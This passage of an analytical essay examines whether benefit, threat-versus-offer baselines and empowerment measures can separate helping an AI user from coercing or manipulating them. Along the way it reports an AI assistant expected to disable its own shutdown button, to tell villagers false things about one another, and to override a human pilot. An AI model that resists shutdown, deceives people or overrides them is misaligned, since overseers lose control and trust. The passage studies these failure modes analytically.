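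The expected change in payoff also depends on whose probabilities we use. A well-meaning guide who has confused the bridges expects to raise the traveller's payoff by 0.4, but given the true state of the bridges, he lowers it by 0.4. His expectation is better evidence of his motives. For training a program, the true state is the better standard, because a reward based on the program's own expectations would not correct its mistakes.

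### When benefit is a by-product

An agent can benefit someone without caring whether it does. For example, one agent freed another from a box to earn Jaques and colleagues' influence reward. The formula for counterfactual harm allows for this because it uses the target's preferences, even if the agent is unaware of them.

One reply is that a score for benefit should count such cases, because the target gains just as much. That is reasonable for judging a single event but risky for predicting later ones. Suppose a guide sends everybody east because he owns an inn there. He scores +0.4 on days when the east bridge is standing and −0.4 on days when only the west one is. His average across both kinds of day is zero, which shows that the benefit was accidental.

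This fails if his interests always match hers. A toll keeper who is paid only when travellers cross will send them to the standing bridge every day and score +0.4 each time. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews formal definitions of intent that might help. Under one, an agent intends a result if it had alternatives, foresaw that its act would cause the result, could observe the result and benefited from it. The toll keeper therefore intends the traveller to cross, while the innkeeper, who gains nothing from her crossing, does not. This definition is hard to apply to a language model because the model's expectations are hidden inside the network.

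The definition also classifies the toll keeper the same way as a guide who is simply pleased to see travellers get across. To tell them apart, we would have to see where the toll keeper sends people when there is no toll.

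## What makes a proposal a threat and not an offer?

A threat makes refusing worse for the target, while an offer makes complying better. A threat and an offer can change her behaviour by the same amount.

Suppose the traveller is indifferent between the left and right roads, and the guide wants her to go left. Going left is complying and going right is refusing. In a standard model of choice, she takes each road with a probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff:

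P(comply) = eᶜ / ( eᶜ + eʳ ),

where c is the payoff of complying and r the payoff of refusing. With both at zero, she complies half the time.

The guide could offer her a gift worth 2.197 for going left. Since e to the power 2.197 is 9, her chance of complying rises to 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. He could instead threaten a penalty of 2.197 for going right. Her chance of complying is then 1/(1 + 1/9), which is also 0.9, so both proposals score 0.531 bits.

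They differ in what they do to her prospects. In this model the expected value of having the choice, apart from a constant, is

V = ln( eᶜ + eʳ ).

| Proposal | Payoff of complying | Payoff of refusing | Chance she complies | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Offer | +2.197 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.303 |
| Threat | 0 | −2.197 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Half of each | +1.099 | −1.099 | 0.9 | 1.204 |

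Philosophers call the mixture in the last row a "throffer". It raises V even though it contains a penalty, so a rise in the target's expected value doesn't rule out a threat.

Her choice depends only on the gap c − r, so adding the same amount to both payoffs changes V by that amount but doesn't change her behaviour. The threat is the offer with 2.197 subtracted from the payoff of each road, so nobody could tell the two apart by counting which road travellers took.

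### The same payoffs from a different starting point

The offer raises V by 1.609 and the threat lowers it by 0.588. These signs depend on the assumption that both roads were worth 0 to begin with.

Suppose instead that the guide leads a gang that penalises every traveller by 2.197, whichever road she takes, so V starts at −1.504. Today he promises to spare her the penalty if she goes left. She now faces the payoffs in the table's "Threat" row, yet V has risen by 1.609, the same amount as under the offer.

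The reverse is also possible. If local custom gives every traveller a gift worth 2.197, V starts at 2.890. When the guide announces that only those who go left will receive the gift, the traveller faces the payoffs in the "Offer" row, and V falls by 0.588. In each story, her probability of going left still rises from 50% to 90%. Whether the guide has threatened her depends on what her situation would have been, or should have been, without the announcement.

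### Nozick's expected and moral baselines

The modern debate about what distinguishes threats from offers began with Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains, Nozick compared a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A threat makes the consequences of an act worse for the target than they would be in that course, and an offer makes them better.

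"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires. Kiener (*Coercion*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy) calls these the statistical and the moral baseline. The two baselines classify the proposal in Nozick's best-known case differently. An owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner ought not to beat anyone.

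When the usual and moral baselines conflict, Nozick uses whichever one the target prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, so the owner's proposal is a threat. In another of Nozick's cases, a dealer who normally sells an addict drugs for $20 says he will now supply them only if the addict beats someone up. The moral course of events presumably includes no drugs, but the addict prefers the usual course, so the dealer's proposal is also a threat.

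Nozick also distinguished the bully from the passer-by who warns the traveller about somebody else's dog. According to *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a university handout, a threatener chooses the consequence partly because it makes refusing worse for the target. The passer-by has chosen nothing about the dog. An employer who says he will close his factory if the workers vote for a union is harder to classify. He is warning them if he would close it after such a vote anyway and only wants them to know, but threatening them if he would rather stay open and commits himself to closing to deter them. If he would close it anyway but tells them to deter them, the classification is disputed.

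### Frankfurt's comparison with the influencer's absence

Harry Frankfurt objected in 1973 that a shopkeeper who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than usual, but has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt compared the proposal with what would happen if the influencer did not intervene. This comparison classifies the slave owner's proposal as a threat without any moral premise, because the slave would not be beaten if the owner did not intervene. The drug dealer's proposal now counts as an offer, because the addict would get nothing without him.

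Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, agrees about the dealer but finds a gap in Frankfurt's comparison. A parent tells a child that she will get no pocket money if she keeps misbehaving. Without the parent's intervention there would be no pocket money, so Frankfurt's comparison makes this an offer, although it sounds like a threat. Frankfurt added that withholding a benefit is a threat if the target needs it, can't get it elsewhere, and is asked for something unfair or improper in return.

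Stevens gives counterexamples to the last two conditions. Someone who owes you a million dollars and refuses to repay it unless you do him a favour is threatening you, even if you are rich enough not to need the money. An employer who tells an embezzler to stop or lose her job is also making a threat, though he asks nothing unfair. These objections seem right about the word "threat". They also show that a comparison meant to avoid morality soon came to include a condition about fairness.

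### Wertheimer's baseline of rights

Alan Wertheimer made the moral comparison central in his 1987 book *Coercion*. On his account, a proposal is a threat when the influencer will leave the target worse off than she ought to be if she refuses. This often means violating her rights. The threat coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in.

*Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett, 2018) adapts two cases from Wertheimer that illustrate this baseline. In both, a customer urgently needs medicine and pays a pharmacist $50 for it. In the first case, the pharmacist is private and the price is fair. In the second, the pharmacist works for a public service that must dispense the medicine free, and he demands the $50 for himself. The customer's options and payoffs are the same in both cases, but only the corrupt pharmacist seems to coerce her, because only he is withholding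 something she has a right to.

### A rescue for life savings

The baselines differ most in a rescue case. A swimmer is drowning, and a boatman who could easily save her says he will do it only if she promises him her life savings. Let a free rescue be worth 0 to her, a rescue at his price −10, and drowning −100.

| Baseline | Payoff there | Change if she pays | Change if she refuses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
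| Expected: boatmen usually rescue for free | 0 | −10 | −100 | Threat |
| Expected: boatmen usually pass by | −100 | +90 | 0 | Offer |
| No intervention by the boatman | −100 | +90 | 0 | Offer |
| Rights: she has a right to a free rescue | 0 | −10 | −100 | Threat |
| Rights: she has no such right | −100 | +90 | 0 | Offer |

Nozick discussed the case of a drowning man, and his verdict depended on whether rescue was routine. Under his rule for conflicts between custom and morality, the boatman threatens the swimmer if either would give her a free rescue, since she prefers that to drowning. Frankfurt's basic comparison makes the proposal an offer, but his extra conditions make it a threat, because she depends on the boatman, she needs the rescue and the price is unfair. Wertheimer's answer depends on whether refusing to rescue her would violate her rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's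 *Notes to Coercion* observe that throwing someone overboard violates her rights, but that it is less clear whether declining to save her does.

In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) thinks the important question is how the drowning woman came to be in the water. If the boatman pushed her in, his proposal is still an offer, since paying is better than drowning, but it is coercive because he took away the situation she would have preferred. The same is true if he secretly removed the life jacket from her boat. If he just happened to be passing, he exploits her without coercing her, although Zimmerman thinks her promise to pay is probably just as void.

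Zimmerman wanted an account that didn't depend on prior moral judgments, so that people could argue about whether low wages are coercive without first settling whether capitalism is just. In his main example, a factory owner kidnaps a worker, abandons him on an island and offers him a bad job there, but a rival owner finds the worker first and offers an equally bad job. Zimmerman holds that only the kidnapper coerces the worker, because only the kidnapper prevented him from having something better. According to an encyclopedia entry also titled *Coercive Wage Offers*, Lawrence Alexander objected that owners who decline to give their capital away also "prevent" workers from having something better, so nearly every wage offer would count as coercive. This objection is serious because excluding such cases requires a view about which kinds of prevention matter, and the obvious way to get one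 is to appeal to rights.

Zimmerman's account also needs facts about motive. He imagines two prosecutors who bring the same heavy charge and then propose the same plea bargain. One believes the charge will stand. The other knows his case is weak and brings the charge to frighten the defendant into a deal. Zimmerman's intuition is that only the second prosecutor coerces, although the defendant sees the same charge and bargain in both cases.

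### Anderson's alternative: the power to enforce

Scott Anderson thinks this debate is about the wrong question. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) describes coercion as one agent creating or using a large advantage in power to constrain what another can do, typically through force, violence or threats of them. Handcuffing a man is therefore a central case of coercion, and we can identify it as one without a baseline, whereas accounts built on threats usually leave it out.

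An earlier article, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, argues that Nozick's conditions on the coercer could fit a bookseller who holds out for a higher price, or a child with a toy pistol. The gunman differs from them because he can do serious harm while losing little himself. This also explains why threats work. Once the target has refused, carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so a target who thinks the threatener is rational might ignore it. She has much more reason to take the threat seriously when he could hurt her easily.

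In Anderson's strongest case against moral baselines, a policeman points a gun at a gunman and orders him to let his victim go. The policeman does nothing wrong, yet he uses the same technique as the gunman. If we say that rightful threats don't coerce, we lose an explanation of why a state may forbid private groups to use such threats, even for good causes.

His approach seems right for police, prisons and robbers, but it helps less with the boatman who happens by. The boatman has enormous power over the swimmer, but he isn't proposing to use it to disable her. The approach also leaves out some pressure that many people would call coercive, such as Garnett's case of someone who threatens to leave a devoted partner unless the partner abandons his religious community.

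An influence score doesn't measure this kind of power either. The impact measure of Pieroth and colleagues comes closer, but it counts the power to give as well as the power to harm. To fit Anderson's account, it would have to count only the power to constrain, and we would also need evidence that the influencer would use that power.

### A habitual threatener

The influence score of Jaques and colleagues already contains a baseline, the average over the influencer's own acts. This is a statistical baseline in Kiener's sense, and it has the weakness shown by the slave case. Suppose a bully either threatens the traveller or says nothing. She complies 90% of the time when threatened and 50% of the time when the bully says nothing.

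| How often he threatens | Score when he threatens | Score when he says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of days | 0.443 bits | 0.005 bits |
| 50% of days | 0.168 bits | 0.126 bits |
| 90% of days | 0.010 bits | 0.527 bits |

The threat and her response to it are the same in every row. As his threats become routine, their score shrinks towards zero, and the days when he leaves her alone show up as the large influence. Scoring by payoffs doesn't help if the baseline is still his average behavior. When he threatens on 90% of days, her average V is 0.164, so a day without a threat counts as a benefit of 0.529.

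An influencer doesn't need a long history to exploit a baseline of this kind. Stevens describes a highwayman who points a gun at a traveller and says he is going to kill her. Later he says, "Your money or your life". She now expects to die, so the second remark improves her prospects, which makes it an offer by Stevens's definition. Stevens concludes that offers can coerce, since this highwayman is no better than one who makes the usual demand straight away. A program rewarded for improving on what its target currently expects would have the same incentive to frighten the target first.

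Comparing with a world without the influencer, instead of with the average, fixes both cases. The bully's threat then scores 0.531 bits and lowers V by 0.588, however often he repeats it, and the highwayman's two remarks count as one act. But this is close to Frankfurt's comparison, and it gets the case of the corrupt pharmacist wrong. Without the pharmacist or anyone in his place, the customer has no medicine, so the pharmacist's demand for $50 looks like a favour.

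### What the formula needs from outside

Once someone has supplied the payoffs and a baseline, a formula can be used to calculate whether refusing leaves the target worse off, and by how much. For an ordinary robber, repeating the calculation with several baselines gives the same answer each time, so the classification needs no further argument. The answer for the boatman depends on which baseline is used, and more data on how swimmers respond to such proposals would not settle whether his is a threat or an offer.

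Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer often depends on the influencer's duties. *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (White, 2017) compares two detectives who each refuse to investigate a jewel theft unless the owner pays them $1,000. A private investigator may make this demand, but a police officer may not, because he already has a duty to investigate. A programmer could take that duty from the law and enter it as the baseline. White also shows that a complete list of duties would not be enough, because a blackmailer may be free to publish what he knows and still do wrong by threatening to publish it.

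Zimmerman says that a threat coerces only if complying is better than refusing by more than some threshold. He doubts that anyone can place the threshold precisely, and is unsure whether a man who demands $199 and threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer is coercing anyone. In the exponential model, the amount by which complying is better than refusing is the natural logarithm of the odds of compliance, so an observer can estimate it from behaviour. It is 2.197 for both the guide's threat and his offer. But the threshold varies with the purpose of the judgment. Kiener points out that a threat to break someone's windows may wrongfully interfere with her and still be far too weak to excuse her for killing somebody.

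## Does a change in the target's empowerment separate helping from coercing?

A change in the target's empowerment separates helping from coercing in clear cases, such as unlocking a door for someone and locking her in. Help is supposed to increase what the target can bring about and coercion to reduce it, so a rise in empowerment should indicate help and a fall should indicate coercion. Whoever applies the test has to know what the target could do, but not what she wants.

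### Two definitions

An influence score treats the influencer's act as the input and the target's act as the output. Empowerment treats the target's own actions as the input and the later state of the world as the output. If she takes a sequence of actions A from state s and ends in state S, her empowerment is

E(s) = max over p(A | s) of I( A ; S | s ).

The maximum covers every way she could choose her actions, including ways she never would. If each action sequence has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of end states she can reach and tell apart.

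Suppose the traveller can try to stay at the fork, go left or go right, but a fallen tree blocks the left road at its start. She can end up in only two places, so her empowerment is 1 bit. A guide who drags the tree away raises it to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, and a saboteur who drags it back lowers it to 1 bit again. The accuracy gain couldn't distinguish the guide from the saboteur if the traveller never learned of the tree.

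Effective empowerment is the same mutual information without the maximum, calculated from the actions she actually takes. It is easier to estimate, because an observer needs only her behaviour, but it gives odd results when applied to one person. Suppose the east bridge is standing and the traveller, without a guide, takes each road half the time. Her road determines where she ends up, so her effective empowerment is 1 bit. Once any of the four guides has made her 90% likely to take one road, it is 0.469 bits. It therefore falls by 0.531 bits, which equals the influence score, for the honest guide, the liar, the bully and the shoveller alike. Her maximised empowerment stays at 1 bit in all four cases, because she could still take either road.

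### The robber

A robber points a gun at a woman and demands her money. She first chooses whether to hand it over or keep it, and then whether to go home or into town.

Over one step, her empowerment is 1 bit with or without the robber, because she can still end the step either with the money or without it.

Over two steps, without the robber, she can reach four end states: at home or in town, with the money or without it. That is 2 bits. If the robber kills her for refusing, both of the end states in which she has the money disappear, and one new state, death, replaces them. Three end states remain, so her empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If we add more two-way choices after these, each leading to a different result, the loss grows:

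| Choices counted | No robber | Robber | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 2 | 2 bits | 1.585 bits | 0.415 bits |
| 3 | 3 bits | 2.322 bits | 0.678 bits |
| 10 | 10 bits | 9.003 bits | 0.997 bits |

The loss is always less than 1 bit because the robber removes half of her possible futures but adds one, in which she is dead. The formula counts that future the same as being at home.

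A milder threat doesn't change her empowerment. If the robber would only beat her for refusing, she can still go home or into town with the money, though bruised, so there are still four end states and her empowerment is 2 bits. A bluff with a toy pistol also leaves it at 2 bits, even if she hands over everything she has.

Some threats even raise empowerment. Suppose both of the traveller's roads lead to the same village, so her empowerment is zero. A bully then threatens to set his dog on her if she goes right. She can now arrive bitten or unbitten, so her empowerment rises to 1 bit. If he had instead offered her a gift for going left, it would also have risen to 1 bit, because she could arrive with or without the gift. Threats and offers both attach a consequence to a choice, and empowerment measures how many different consequences her choices have.

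Effective empowerment is no better here. A woman who would never give her money to a stranger, and who is equally likely to go home or into town, has 1 bit of effective empowerment without the robber. If she is certain to comply with him, she still has 1 bit. If there is a 10% chance that she refuses and dies, she has 1.369 bits, because her outcome is harder to predict.

### Assistants that widen options

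The test looks much better when nobody is making threats, and researchers first used it to train assistants in such settings. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the other end or clear a path. Clearing a path lets her go wherever she wants, so the robot doesn't have to guess her goal. It also has to consider which obstacles matter. In another example, not every door is worth opening, because one is too small for the person and two lead to the same place.

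They tested this in a simulated grid where a person stood trapped between blocks that only the assistant could move. One assistant maximised her empowerment. Others tried to infer her goal from her movements. These are the results over 100 trials with four blocks around her:

| Assistant | She reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
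| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every space as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals failed when they put a block on the place the person wanted to reach. She then waited beside it, and they learned nothing new from her waiting. Assistants that maximised empowerment were slower but never caused this deadlock.

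Du and colleagues also had 20 people fly a simulated lunar lander with a software copilot that could not see the landing site. True empowerment takes too long to calculate during play, so the researchers rewarded the copilot for a rough substitute, the spread of positions the lander could drift to. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the extra reward. They agreed more strongly that the rewarded copilot had made parts of the task easier. They also reported more control over the lander, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some participants said they gained stability but lost some control over the side thrusters.

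When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A hovering lander can move to more places than a landed one, so an objective that puts options above all else rewards the copilot for preventing the landing the pilot is attempting.

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained an assistant to increase the number of choices open to another agent. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out that this measure is simpler to compute because it depends only on the states the other agent can reach, not on its actions.

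### When more empowerment means more reward

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, proved a link between effective empowerment and getting what one wants. Let E be a person's effective empowerment added up over time, with later steps counting for less, and let J be her average reward. Then, if the assistant looks far enough ahead,

√E ≤ (β/e) · J,

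where β measures how reliably she picks the better action and e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees at least a certain average reward.

The theorem assumes that every state is reachable and that all possible rewards are equally likely. J is an average over those rewards, which can represent either uncertainty about one person's aims or a population of people with different aims. In such a population, varied behaviour reflects varied goals, so the traveller's loss of 0.531 bits looks less strange. But the theorem doesn't guarantee anything for a particular person with a particular goal. It is also a lower bound, so an assistant can raise E without raising J.

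The method worked well with simulated people. In a cooking game, Myers and colleagues paired their assistant with a program that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 with an assistant that acted at random and 39.2 with one that tried to infer the player's reward.

They raise a good objection to their own objective. Having a child greatly limits the kinds of holiday a couple can take, but nobody wants an assistant that stops people from having children. They also warn that flipping the objective's sign turns the assistant into a tool for handicapping political opponents.

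### An enemy that heals

Guckelsberger and colleagues deliberately made that change of sign when they built their computer-game enemy. In an arena surrounded by lava, the enemy crowded the player to restrict her movement. When the researchers let it push, it shoved her into the lava and blocked every way back. These tactics followed from minimising the player's empowerment while keeping the enemy's own high, and nobody had programmed them. This is good evidence that empowerment captures something real about being trapped.

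The researchers then gave the enemy the power to heal. It still pushed the player into the lava, but it healed her when she was nearly dead, because a living player gave it something to control. It kept her too weak to get back to the platform. When the researchers lowered the enemy's weight on its own empowerment, it let her die.

The healing looks like help if we judge it alone, because the player can do a little more alive than dead. It looks like part of an attack only if we compare the whole sequence with a game that has no enemy. Stevens's highwayman exploits a baseline in the same way by frightening his victim before making his demand.

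The enemy looked three steps ahead, and an injury may not change a character's options over so short a period. The researchers therefore made a character's actions fail more often as its health fell. They note that the loss of health would affect empowerment without this addition if the lookahead were long enough.

### One person's options at another's expense

Raising one person's empowerment can lower someone else's. Yang and colleagues studied this in small grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to serve the user alone, either by maximising her effective empowerment or by inferring her goal. They then measured the bystander's effective empowerment, calculated three steps ahead and summed over the episode, and compared it with the same measure when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 generated layouts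 in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the random one.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest it treated her movements as noise. The other assistant already assumed the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

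Freezing someone resembles handcuffing, which Anderson regards as a central case of coercion, and a drop in empowerment detects it without any theory of threats. But the bystander also lost empowerment when an assistant stayed on the spot she was trying to reach, which few people would call coercion. In another layout, she started out trapped in a corner and the assistant never moved the box. This counts as a loss because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed her by accident, but she lost nothing compared with having no assistant.

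Rewarding the assistant equally for the user's and the bystander's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered her, and made no significant difference to it in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward under this joint objective.

Shah and colleagues found that agents can dominate one another without any interest in doing so. They joined the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon and let each agent turn its own pendulum to maximise its own empowerment. When one agent was much stronger, it swung upright and held the weaker one down through the tendon. Agents of similar strength could both get upright. When the right-hand agent instead maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left-hand agent often got upright even where it was too weak to do so alone. In a simulated flock of 100, 99 agents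 worked to empower the remaining one, their leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the others gave up their freedom to choose their own direction by aligning with one another.

### Help that narrows and coercion that widens

Even with only one person to consider, the sign of the change in empowerment can be wrong in both directions. Suppose the woman with the money knows that she will gamble it away in town, so she asks a friend to take it. She can then go home or into town, but only without the money, so her empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1. By this measure, the friend has harmed her more than the armed robber, who left her with 1.585 bits. Taking over a task for someone also lowers their empowerment. For example, a tired traveller who asks to be carried over a pass can't turn aside on the way.

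Coercion can widen options later. The law may force a child to sit in a classroom against her wishes. This afternoon she has fewer options than she would at home, but at twenty she can read and has many more. A test based on the change in her empowerment would classify schooling as coercion over one day and as help over fifteen years. It is reasonable to say that schooling is both, but the sign of a single change can only classify it as one or the other.

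Manipulation may leave a person's options unchanged. The liar leaves both of the traveller's roads open, and so does the guide who shames her into taking the steep one. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, defines "situational disempowerment" to cover such cases. In one of its examples, an assistant leads a user to believe that a forest with endangered species is degraded scrubland. In another, the assistant unconsciously pressures the user into putting economic needs above the environment. This kind of disempowerment concerns outcomes and can happen without reducing a person's underlying capacities. Empowerment measures something closer to those capacities, so it would miss both examples.

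### Longer horizons and consent

Measuring empowerment further ahead accounts for schooling and for injuries that take time to matter, but it can miss temporary coercion. If someone locks the traveller up for a day, she may still be able to reach any town in the country within a year, so her empowerment a year ahead hardly changes. Adding up short-range empowerment over time, as Yang and colleagues do, would count the lost day. The tester must then decide how much weight to give a day's confinement now relative to options in ten years.

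Consent seems to separate the friend from the robber, since the woman asked the friend to take her money. But she also agrees to hand it to the robber, so the test would need an account of when agreement counts. We can avoid part of this difficulty by measuring from before she chooses, and by assessing what each person would do in response to each choice:

| Who takes the money | When he takes it | Her empowerment beforehand |
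|---|---|---|
| Friend | Only if she asks | 2 bits |
| Robber | If she hands it over, and otherwise kills her | 1.585 bits |
| Pickpocket | Whatever she does | 1 bit |

The friend now doesn't reduce her empowerment, because he takes the money only if she chooses to give it up. This measure is an improvement, and it doesn't require knowing what she wants. But it still ranks the pickpocket below the robber, because it doesn't account for how bad death is. It would also give a confidence trickster the same 2 bits as the friend if he talked her into asking him to look after her savings and took the money only when asked.

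### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed measuring a person's power by the number of goals she could attain, and they revised the measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). For each possible goal g, let C(g) be the chance that she would attain it if it were her goal, reduced for delay. Her power in bits is

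I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals.

They derive this form from several conditions, for example that adding an unreachable goal does not change a person's power and that power in two unrelated parts of life adds up. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, and they favour 2, which gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. If she can only choose which of two coins to toss, with four different possible outcomes, she has 0 bits of power, although her empowerment is 1 bit.

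If ζ were 1 and people were perfectly rational, this measure would never be lower than empowerment in a simple one-step choice. Unlike empowerment, it depends, through C(g), on how the traveller would actually pursue each goal, including her mistakes and ignorance, so it can separate the honest guide from the liar. Suppose her possible goals are to stay at the fork, to cross the river and to photograph the wrecked bridge, and delay costs nothing. She can certainly stay. Without a guide, she has a 50% chance of achieving each of the others, so her power is log₂(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 0.585 bits. If the honest guide raises both chances to 90%, her power rises to 1.390 bits. If the liar lowers both to 10%, it falls to 0.029 bits.

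Allowing for mistakes also changes how an assistant should behave. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible, but Heitzig and Potham calculate that theirs would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β again measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19. Their assistant would also check irreversible orders. In their example, where a person gives the wrong order or confirmation 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, the assistant does best to ask for confirmation once and then obey.

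The measure for groups adds up individual power in a way that protects those who have least. A parameter ξ sets how strong the protection is. With ξ = 2, raising three other people from 1 bit each to any amount can't make up for taking one person's last bit. This would rule out the worst trades between a user and a bystander, but somebody has to choose ξ.

Mild threats are still a problem for their measure. If the robber would beat the woman for refusing, she can no longer attain "home with the money, unhurt", but she can now attain "home with the money, bruised", and the sum gives both goals the same weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the sum with an average weighted by how likely she is to have each goal. Suppose she has a 45% chance of wanting to be at home with her money, unhurt, a 45% chance of wanting to be in town with it, unhurt, and a 5% chance of wanting to be in each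 place without it. With no robber, she can attain any of these goals, and her weighted power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. With the threat of a beating, she can attain only the two unlikely ones, and her weighted power falls to log₂ 0.1, or −3.32 bits.

Weighting the target's possible goals again requires finding out what she wants. As the assistant learns more about her, the measure approaches her chance of achieving her actual goal, which is a test of whether she benefits. Equal weights avoid this only by treating a wish to be beaten as just as likely as a wish to get home safely.

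A rise in power, however weighted, also doesn't show that the influencer respected the person's choices. Heitzig and Potham expect that their assistant would usually disable a button that destroys the assistant, because people who depend on it would permanently lose power if somebody pressed the button, but would usually leave a pause button working. They also expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would leave everyone less able to attain their goals. For example, if villagers will repair a bridge only when they expect their neighbours to turn up, the assistant could falsely tell each villager that the others have promised to come. To discourage this, they suggest penalising the assistant for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the assistant predicts.

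## What do beneficial lies and nudges show about tests based on benefit?

A test based on benefit can't separate helping from manipulating, because some lies and nudges manipulate people and still leave them better off. For example, a false promise that gets villagers to repair their own bridge manipulates them, even though they benefit from the repair.

Benefit still matters under this argument, since harm to the target can make manipulation worse and benefit may sometimes excuse it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few, if any, defences of the view that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it harms the target. The remaining questions are whether the cases are convincing and whether a richer idea of benefit could account for them.

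### A lie, a guilt trip and a default

Suppose a patient takes her blood-pressure tablets half the time. Judged by her own goals, taking them is worth 1 and skipping them 0. Her doctor tells her, falsely, that a single missed dose could kill her, and her chance of taking them rises to 90%. His influence score is 0.531 bits and his benefit score is +0.4, the same as the honest guide's at the fork. Her belief in his false claim rises from 1% to 90%, so she loses 3.31 bits of accuracy, as the traveller did with the bully's bluff.

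Measuring accuracy as well as benefit would catch this lie, but it may not catch a guilt trip. Suppose a man has wanted to stop smoking for years. Whenever he lights a cigarette, his daughter reminds him that his wife worried about his lungs until the day she died. This is true, and he already knew it. He eventually stops out of shame, and his health improves. On one account that the encyclopedia describes, a guilt trip manipulates by making the target feel inappropriate or excessive guilt, so whether the daughter is manipulating him depends on how much guilt, if any, his smoking warrants. If his smoke were making a grandchild ill, it would warrant a good deal.

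The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to keep her to her decision. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, but it also seems that he should have used an honest method if he had one. Suppose a frank conversation would have had all the same consequences. Both methods would then get the same benefit score, so anyone who still thinks he had a reason to choose the conversation accepts that something besides benefit matters.

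Defaults, which take effect if a person does nothing, are harder to judge. Choosing a default to steer people is a common kind of nudge. Under automatic enrolment, for example, an employee joins the company pension unless she opts out. She may be glad to have the savings, and nobody deceived her, threatened her or made her feel guilty. But according to *Autonomy of the Nudged*, critics object that such defaults exploit inertia and influence people "behind their backs".

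Some countries similarly presume consent to organ donation unless a person opts out. This is a less clear case of beneficial influence because the main benefit goes to the recipients. The default serves the donor's own goals only if she would have wanted to donate.

### How much do defaults change?

The meta-analysis *When and why defaults influence decisions* pooled the results of 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). The researchers explain in Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* that, in a choice between two options, people choose the preselected one about 27% more often. A later meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), found a similar average of 0.58, but from only 14 effects and with a much wider interval (0.17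 to 1.00).

These averages may be too high if researchers tend to publish the nudges that worked. The dispute began with a 2022 meta-analysis of all kinds of nudges, in which Mertens and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and reduced the average to 0.04. For the category that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also disputed the original conclusion and found a corrected average close to zero.

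Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both corrections assume the true effects form a symmetric bell curve. In the data, 91% of estimates are positive. If the curve is centred near zero, many negative results must have gone unpublished. But the data would look much the same if most nudges had tiny positive effects and a few had large ones. Even in the two corrected models, nudges that work in the intended direction have average effects of 0.26 and 0.44.

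Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that neither the original average nor the corrected ones mean much, because the studies differ too much. That seems right here, since an average over reminders, cafeteria layouts and pension forms is a poor guide to the effect of pension forms. One sceptic quoted on the blog Statistical Modeling grants that default effects are among the largest anyone will find.

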